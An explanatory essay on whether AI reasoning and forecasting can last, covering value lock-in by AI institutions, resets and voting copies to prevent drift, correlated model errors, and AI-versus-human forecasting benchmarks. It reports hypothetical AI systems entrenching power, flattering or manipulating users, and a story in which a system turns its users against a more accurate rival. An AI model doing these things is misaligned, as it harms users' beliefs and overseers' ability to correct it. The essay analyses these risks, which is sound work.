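The experiment is good evidence that voting can make a language model follow a known procedure reliably for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence about judgment. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had exactly one right answer under it, so the software could count identical answers as votes. In forecasting, by contrast, two good forecasters may give 60% and 70% for the same event, and nobody can say which of them has made an error.

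### When correct processing changes the mind

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent changes that arise from running the program correctly. An AI that learns and argues may come to want different things without any bit errors, just as a person may lose their faith after reading a book.

Drift is the gradual change of a system's behaviour, and how serious it is depends on how the system holds its goals. If the goals sat in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting that file would be enough. Finnveden agreed with a reader that this would make most of the paper's discussion of drift unnecessary. But humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and their values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Finnveden and his colleagues proposed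 their remedies for drift mostly for AI systems whose values are spread out in this way.

The simplest remedy for drift is to reset the system regularly to a state that people have tested. Suppose a running system has a 1% chance of drifting in any given year. Over a century without a reset, it has a 63% chance of drifting. If the institution resets it every month, the copy running on any given day has about a 0.04% chance of having drifted, however long the institution has existed.

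For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind and ask them to judge a proposal. A fresh copy knows only what somebody tells it, so a slanted briefing could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest taking a majority vote among copies briefed in different ways, to make their mistakes more independent. If each of five judges had an independent 1% chance of approving a proposal it should reject, the panel would make that mistake about once in 100,000 cases.

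Some jobs require years of accumulated knowledge, so a monthly reset would make them impossible. For these, copies that have changed less could supervise copies that have changed more. For example, copies still close to the tested state could supervise a system that had spent ten years on a research problem.

All of these remedies trade learning for stability. A forecaster that is reset to its original state every month keeps its original judgment but forgets what it learned from its mistakes. The institution can store those lessons in files for the next copy to read, but over the centuries each fresh copy has to read more to be useful, and reading is one of the things that may change it. This is only a nuisance for an institution that just needs to keep its values, but it is a central difficulty for one that forecasts, because the world it has to understand grows less and less like the one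 in which people tested it.

The cryptographer Wei Dai described a harder case in a comment on the paper. A civilisation has committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw common among the civilisation's AI systems, so the others accept it. Having the systems vote would not prevent the error if they all shared the flaw.

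Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation would get things right if it stayed open-minded and had plenty of time. This is an optimistic view without support comparable to the error-correction theorems, because those theorems assume independent errors.

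The paper also mentions the extreme option of preventing any reasoning that might plausibly change the institution's values. Finnveden explained that most AI systems would then do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. He said this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate technological work from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. In a forecasting institution, such a ban would damage the reasoning ability it was meant to protect.

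### Doubts about lock-in

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing, partly on the basis of lock-in, that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later named lock-in as one of the series' weakest parts and described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He wrote that post before *AGI and Lock-In* came out and relied on informal notes by Riedel.

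Karnofsky's list of what has kept societies changing overlaps with that of Finnveden and colleagues, but adds some less dramatic causes. Governments can't monitor everything in their territory. Climates change and resources run short. Most modern governments also want to improve things, which gives them a reason not to freeze society as it is. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. He is much less sure about competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still face an attack from outside.

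He gives three ways in which military competition might end. Whoever first develops AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. If none of these happens, he expects competition either to keep the world changing or to favour the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings. That second outcome would be bad for most values, but it might be less bad for reasoning capacity, because rivals who forecast poorly would tend to lose. The ability to reason could therefore survive even if no particular system or set of goals did.

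Finnveden accepts that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still sees a real chance that one institution will become dominant, that the rivals will agree on a stable compromise, or that each will become stable and predictable on its own. He admits he thinks this largely because these outcomes sound plausible and he hasn't heard a strong argument for any particular alternative.

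Karnofsky has another argument that doesn't depend on predicting who wins. A society that has avoided lock-in will have many later chances to choose it, but if it does so even once, for a few years, it may never leave. Over a long enough period, this asymmetry favours lock-in. The argument works only if lock-in is permanent, which again requires that no outsider can end it. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on this.

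Wei Dai raised a different sort of objection, arguing that feasibility alone is not very informative. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues don't estimate this loss. For reasoning capacity, it would include everything the institution failed to learn because it had reset its members or restricted what they could think about.

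The philosopher Michael Plant noticed a tension between the argument for lock-in and pessimism about AI. The argument requires that alignment work and that people be able to switch a powerful system off and on again, but many people who worry about AI expect alignment to fail and doubt that anyone could restart such a system. Finnveden answered that his claim concerns what people could achieve with enough time and effort. Pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky tend to agree that alignment is possible in principle but fear that developers won't solve it in time. The two positions are consistent, but only because Finnveden and colleagues assume that alignment has been solved.

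In a later post on the forum LessWrong, Formation Research accepts the claim about error correction and concludes that a digital system could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". That conclusion is too strong, because any fixed number of copies leaves a small chance of failure that adds up over time. The group considers such rigidity dangerous and proposes theoretical ways to break it, including deliberate errors, outside control and forced restarts.

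The last of these proposals, from Formation Research, is to restart an AI system to loosen its grip on power, whereas Finnveden and colleagues would reset one to keep its values in place. Whether a restart would work depends largely on who controls it and whether the system's allies can put it back in charge. According to Formation Research, nobody had explicitly worked on the error-correction argument since the 2022 paper, so the case for extreme durability has had little detailed scrutiny.

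### Which conditions today's systems meet

Current AI systems meet the conditions for preserving files. Anyone who holds a model's weights can store copies on several continents and check them against each other. The weights of today's models take up far less space than the petabyte in Finnveden's calculation.

AI systems are also easy to reset. A model with fixed weights starts each new session from the same stored state, although its provider may change the model or the instructions around it. An operator can run many fresh copies, give each a different brief and combine their answers. Makers of forecasting bots already do something similar when they combine several forecasts into one. Nobody has shown that such a panel's judgment would stay intact through centuries of new information.

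No AI system yet meets the requirement of human-level ability across all tasks. AI systems do much skilled work on computers, but people still build the chip factories, repair the power lines and replace the failed drives. Until machines can do all of this work, the archive depends on human institutions for its daily repairs.

Alignment is also unsolved. Finnveden says that the paper offers no new way to achieve it in a realistic amount of time and that it "still seems like a hard problem". Tests can show how a model behaves today, but the argument depends on assurance about how it would behave after long periods of learning, with control over its own supply of power and chips.

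No dominant institution exists, and several companies and governments are competing to build the most capable AI systems. But a society that only wanted to preserve its ability to forecast might not need a dominant institution. A university or foundation could keep running a model for a long time if nobody had a reason to attack it.

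## The case that AI adds points of failure, and the case that it preserves errors

A university that kept one model running for a century could still reason badly. If everyone else in the country used the same model, one fault would mislead everyone at once. The model might also run without a fault and keep giving an answer that was wrong from the start. Some critics of AI worry mainly about shared faults, and others about lasting errors. A more hopeful group would have people continue to make forecasts alongside the machines.

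### Many users, few models

A crowd of forecasters does well partly because its members err in different directions and their mistakes tend to cancel out. If ministries, banks and newspapers all consult the same few models, they will make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compares this to planting every field with one variety of crop, which gives high yields in normal years but lets a single disease ruin the harvest.

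Even a rare common-cause failure makes backup copies much less useful. Suppose an agency keeps three copies of a system, each with a 10% chance of failing in some period. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a shared cause that disables every copy, such as a faulty update from the provider. If each copy still fails 10% of the time overall, its chance of failing for reasons of its own is about 8.2%. With c for the chance of the shared cause, q for that separate chance and n for the number of copies,

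P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.1%

| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Beyond the third copy, extra copies achieve almost nothing. Halving the chance of the shared cause would roughly halve the risk.

Copying protects even less against bad judgment because, as in Wei Dai's example, a vote can't correct a flaw that all the voters share. Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

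Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two good models look wrong in the same way. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors on these questions only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies.

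Shared errors can spoil a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't identify which one. (Weak models on the panel may account for part of the gap.)

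Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average member. Spiro put 568 questions from Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If k equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is worth

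k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 for the three.) The paper puts the usual correlation between people at 0.1 to 0.3, which makes three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

That comparison may exaggerate the difference between people and machines. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters whose answers were always close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached them in completely different ways. The figure for people comes from separate research, so it doesn't show how individual people would have done on the same questions.

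The problem could also grow. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, identify three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs:

- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can misuse AI for propaganda, and a chatbot can also do harm unintentionally by flattering its users.
- **Cognitive offloading.** People who hand their thinking to a machine may lose the ability to do it themselves, and the randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) support this concern.
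- **Feedback loops.** People and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems learn from other AI systems, which narrows the range of ideas available to all of them.

Yang and colleagues think feedback loops already make ideas more alike and might later split people into separate camps. They also expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to mislead, and what they then publish may help train the next model.

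Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that well-behaved models can narrow public debate if developers tune them all in similar ways. They propose, among other remedies, that governments diversify the AI they buy. This would keep a ministry working if one supplier failed or withdrew its model. Going by the figures from Kim and colleagues, it would do much less to prevent mistakes that the models share.

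People who expect AI reasoning to last can answer that engineers can choose models for their diversity. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit with an identity that holds exactly for squared errors:

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average forecast

If two models assign an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The 0.01 improvement comes from the models' disagreement, so averaging two models that always agreed would gain nothing.

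The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best team used four of the models. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Two of the best team's five forecasts came from an open-weight model with extra training on forecasting questions, so a developer can create some diversity deliberately. The gains are small and come from only 113 questions.

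Adding models indiscriminately doesn't make a team forecast better. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

The case for fragility would be much weaker if models' errors became less alike as the models improved, but so far Kim and colleagues have found the opposite. The case would also be weaker if a leading model developed a serious fault and the organisations that relied on it still made good decisions.

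### Early systems that keep people's trust

Other critics worry that flawed AI reasoning will last too long. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that reasoning tools are hard to judge in areas without clear right answers, so an early, imperfect system could win people's trust and keep it after better ones appear. Its output would enter the training data of later models, and its behaviour would shape what users expect and what companies can sell them. People who reason badly are also worse at noticing that their tools are bad. The same feedback loops could benefit society, since a good early system would help people recognise and build better ones.

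In the past, such spirals have tended to stop because distorting what people believe takes a lot of work and many willing helpers, and because people who lose trust in one source find new ways to check claims. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both safeguards, because it can do the helpers' work and may change the information people receive faster than they can adapt.

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, has written a speculative story about where this might lead. It begins in 2028, when each political camp uses an AI system that suits its outlook. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few people notice its good record. A rival system becomes very skilled at making its own users distrust the accurate one. The accurate system wins bets against the others at first, but its advantage shrinks, while systems that can't compete at betting get better at keeping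 their users. The systems then compete for everyone who is still undecided. Eventually most people with significant resources have each committed permanently to one system and let it manage those resources. Gooen assumes that alignment has broadly succeeded, so solving alignment wouldn't rule out this kind of lock-in.

### How a group can lock in a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a similar worry mathematically. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity, and everyone takes noisy measurements of it. The AI also gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. Both sides treat the other's view as independent evidence, but it isn't, because each person's opinion comes back from the AI mixed with everyone else's and the person counts it a second time.

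Each round trip multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on chance errors in the early measurements. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and borrowed confidence grows about 45-fold over 20 round trips. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and borrowed confidence shrinks with each round trip.

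Even low trust can therefore cause lock-in when the group is large, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. The result depends on the double counting, so the loop would break if the AI could subtract each user's earlier contributions before answering. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people.

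Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with opinions on a contested topic. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could read all their opinions. The agents and the authority all ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. On each of four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. However, the shared model's biases may explain part of this result, and the agents received no new evidence during the discussion.

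Their third test used about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, especially on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version arrived. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users hold false beliefs. The data partly fit the hypothesis but are far from confirming it.

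Spiro looked for direct influence of AI models on forecasters by comparing the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, on 179 Metaculus questions that were open at the time. The forecasts moved towards the truth, but there was no clear sign that the models' answers also influenced them. This is weak evidence of safety, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its "after" forecasts date from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

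The same paper suggests that AI may mostly preserve existing human errors. Across five subject areas, the crowd's typical errors before ChatGPT correlated closely with those of the models (0.87). Spiro infers that models learned human biases from their training data and calls the result a "bias lock". An AI system that shares a person's bias will confirm it, whereas a colleague who disagrees may prompt the person to reconsider. Five subject areas are too few to settle whether AI mostly preserves human errors.

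### Keeping the ability to change an answer

The capacity to reason can last even if particular conclusions don't. Reasoning well requires being able to revise conclusions, so a system that gave the same answer whatever happened would have lost part of that capacity, even if its weights were intact.

The difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 90% chance of holding, or odds of 9 to 1. Then a report arrives that is three times as likely if the treaty is failing as if it is holding. The odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a second independent report of the same strength should bring them to 50%. A forecaster who had reached 99.9% by counting the same evidence repeatedly would need seven such reports to fall below 50%. One whose conclusion was locked in would stay at 90% no matter how many reports arrived.

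A test of durability should therefore check both whether a system still gives good answers to old questions and whether it still responds to evidence. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, include falsifiability among the properties that would make an AI system trustworthy. Regular resets protect against drift but work against falsifiability, because they also restore any mistake the original testers missed.

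Finnveden, who helped make the case that AI institutions could be stable, also takes the danger of bad early choices seriously. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he suggests that groups with different political views could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge, and that independent evaluators could publish figures on how truthful popular systems are. He also thinks people will accept a new method of reasoning more readily before they know whether it will contradict them, which is a reason to agree on methods early.

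A forecasting system stuck on a false belief would build up a record of wrong forecasts. This is the best reply to the fear of lock-in, but it applies only to questions that resolve reasonably soon and to users who check the record. The fear would be much less convincing if people regularly left a familiar system once a rival had a better record. It would also be weaker if randomised trials found that long-term AI users revised false beliefs as readily as other people.

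### People as a backup

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". It quotes Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, who thinks people will keep a role where data is sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants people involved for a different reason. According to Harvard Kennedy School, she wants predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision and a person to be responsible for what follows. Her argument would still apply if the machine were always more accurate, because it is about accountability.

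People are an independent backup for an AI system only if their errors are largely separate from its errors. Suppose an AI system and a team of analysts are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the analysts copy the AI's answer in six cases out of ten and judge the rest independently, both are wrong 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4% of the time. Copying in even one case out of ten nearly doubles the original 1% rate, to 1.9%.

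*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes three ways that the 78 participants in an experiment worked with AI. "Automators" took the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it. An office of Automators would appear to provide human oversight but would offer almost no second opinion, so analysts should record their own forecast before they see the model's.

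The reserve also needs its own evidence, because analysts who read only the AI's summaries will miss whatever it missed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving AI agents different pieces of evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. The same would probably help people. The analysts must also practise without AI often enough to stay competent, and have the staff, data and authority to work when the AI is unavailable. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, and a forecasting unit that regularly worked without AI could serve a similar purpose.

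AI help doesn't always make people think alike. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites research in which AI assistants improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23% without reducing the diversity of their forecasts. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice may undermine the benefits of human diversity and expertise. The effect probably depends on how people use the advice.

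AI forecasters have caught up with the best people on many questions, which might seem to refute the mixed view. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. In the tournament that Wilson describes, the professionals led by 0.26 points, which was far too small a margin to be statistically significant. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that one prominent comparison, ForecastBench, uses two-year-old superforecasts and gives today's models completely different questions. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the tournament, where people and bots forecast the same events.

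Equal accuracy doesn't make people useless, however. If neither side's errors lean consistently in one direction, a weaker forecaster still improves the best weighted average as long as the correlation between the two sets of errors is below this ratio:

typical error of the better forecaster / typical error of the weaker one

If people's errors were typically a quarter larger than the AI's, combining their judgments with the AI's would still improve accuracy as long as the correlation between the two sets of errors was below 0.8. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the reverse case, in which an AI system was less accurate than busy prediction markets but different enough to complement them.

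Evidence against the mixed view would have to show that people no longer add anything, even on questions with little data, and that they can't fill in when the AI is unavailable. An agency could test the second point by switching off its AI for a month and scoring the staff's forecasts. If the staff did little better than answering 50% to every question, they would not be a working backup.

Those who expect AI to last can reasonably reply that a second AI system, with different training and hardware, might be a cheaper reserve than a team of analysts, and its skills wouldn't fade while it sat unused. People may not be very independent of AI anyway, if Spiro is right that models learned their biases from us. But both AI systems would need electricity, chips and legal permission to run, so one event could stop them both. A team of analysts with its own sources could carry on more slowly with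 telephones and paper.

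## How well AI forecasts and deliberates now, and what it needs from people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. These AI forecasters depend heavily on information people produce, such as news reports, official statistics and prediction market prices. There is much less evidence about how well AI forecasts over decades or helps groups deliberate.

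### People against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments provide the cleanest comparison of people and bots, because both forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcome. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it in the comments, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. The organisers picked the ten members of the bot team by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions that counted. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

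The bot team's score on such a question was

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero is a tie. A score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bot team did, for example 61% instead of 50%. Wilson gives the bot team's average score for every season so far, and the last column below shows it as a ratio of probabilities.

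| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' typical advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The small improvement between spring and summer could also be chance, but the improvement since Q2 2025 is much too large to be explained by chance.

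The best individual professionals still have a slight edge over the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions but much worse on many of the others, a pattern the averages hide.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete as individuals. He used to think that forecasting relied on judgment people acquire from living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgment as a shortcut when proper research would take too long, and a machine can do a week of his research in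 half an hour. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the matter, but the tournament results support his view.

### ForecastBench and its old human baseline

ForecastBench has many more questions than FutureEval but a weaker human comparison. It takes half its questions from data series, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents, and half from forecasting platforms. The platform questions, called market questions, are more often about one-off events.

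The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The highest-ranked, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In a test of equal accuracy, the leading systems had p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data can't rule out a tie but don't prove one. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points and projected that it would close slightly later, in November 2026, give or take about a year.

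The institute adjusts scores for difficulty to compare current models with superforecasts from July 2024, but it admits that this adjustment grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams did better than individuals in the research that made superforecasters famous. It also gives reasons to doubt that the market questions are very different from the others. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help answer. But decision-makers tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

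Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but these are reasonable criticisms of ForecastBench. They don't explain the near-tie in FutureEval, where the professionals could confer. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals led the bots by a large margin, but that was no longer true by spring 2026. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

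### How a scaffold makes a forecast

Scaffold designs differ, but a good one does roughly the following:

1. It gives the model the question and the exact rules for deciding the answer.
2. The model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each.
3. The software runs the searches and discards old or irrelevant pages. The model reads the rest and may search again for whatever is still missing.
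4. The model works out how often similar events have happened and what will happen if nothing changes. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots also asks for one story that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no".
5. The software repeats the forecast several times, often with different models.
6. It takes the median, or has another model compare the arguments and choose a final number.
7. It corrects for past overconfidence or underconfidence, and may cap extreme probabilities.

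A common method for the last step is Platt scaling. It turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then computes

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The developer chooses a and b to fit earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a is 0 and b is 1.3, a forecast of 70% becomes 75%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this correction improved bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

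In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecasting program for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7% and listed 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

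Scaffolds also need maintenance. One developer's bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused two units of measurement, and about 150 more by failing to answer ten questions. Other bots have mistaken open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain answers. In autumn 2025, two-thirds of the winning developers checked their bots' records by hand for such mistakes.

### Where the facts come from

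AI forecasters get much of their accuracy from search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. At that rate, a system that normally scored 0.10 would score 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. The model's stored knowledge is a poor substitute because it goes out of date. In another study, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years for this reason, and giving them recent articles only partly made up for the decline.

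According to de Neufville, Preseen's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another. Better AI could translate the election results faster, but people still had to count the votes and publish the totals.

The same offices often also supply the data used to settle forecasting questions. FutureEval's organisers used US government figures to settle the question about gasoline prices. If the government stopped publishing those figures, bots would lose a source of evidence, and their developers would lose the outcomes they need to score and recalibrate them. A forecaster could then get worse without anyone being able to measure the decline.

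ForecastBench has already lost one source of human forecasts, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which supplied some of its market questions and has since closed. The benchmark can use questions from larger platforms instead, but these have their own weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some of the highest-stakes areas.

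### What copying the market would score

ForecastBench includes the current market price in its market questions, so a system can do fairly well by repeating it. One model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what pure copying would score. ForecastBench turns a Brier score B into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

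A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The prices in the questions have a Brier score of about 0.0845, so a forecaster who copied them would score 70.9, which is called the copier line. In August 2026 the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below the copier line.

Dominus then compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market, question by question, and 442 were significantly worse. With so many tests, a few entries would look better than the market by luck, and none was clearly better after a correction for this. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market when each is tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out in advance.

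The test is harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The scores behind it use the market price when the forecasts were due, whereas the summary says the 442 did worse than the price they were given ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier price on the questions where both are available. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were given. The use of the later price also makes the results for Cassi and the superforecasters more impressive.

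Other evidence points to the same dependence. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) looked at 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information to the price of an actively traded market. Larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of their forecasts was available. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its explanations that it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

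AI forecasts could get worse if the markets disappeared. The institute runs ForecastBench's simplest models on the same questions with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. These models have no search tools or scaffold, so they are a poor guide to the best systems. Without the price, the score of a system that could read the news would probably drop much less.

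Markets could also stay open but become less informative. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months and had by then made most of the easy profits. If bots drive out skilled human traders and then mostly read one another's prices, those prices will contain less new information. But a bot that finds something the others have missed can profit from it, so an AI-dominated market might stay accurate as long as some bots still did their own research and had reliable facts to work from.

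Developers could measure this dependence directly by removing market prices, then news, then official statistics from a good scaffold, and scoring its forecasts on new questions after each removal.

### Untested kinds of forecast

Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, which calls for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given another. Alexander reports that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

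Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad this year. The opposition wins the election 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Next year's economy is bad 70% of the time after a bad year and 20% of the time after a good one, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are then

- Bad economy next year, if the opposition wins: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 53%
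- Bad economy next year, if it loses: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 33%

The opposition looks harmful even though its victory changes nothing. A forecaster can fix this by asking about good and bad years separately. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI system can cover them all for more money. The method works only if the forecaster has thought of the factors that matter.

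Nobody can rerun a real election to check a causal forecast, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The results could show how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, though success in a game wouldn't prove that a system could judge real policies.

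Forecasters also do poorly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.90. A single miss proves little, but Alexander says the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year. This matters for durability because anyone planning an institution to last for decades has to guess how capable AI will become.

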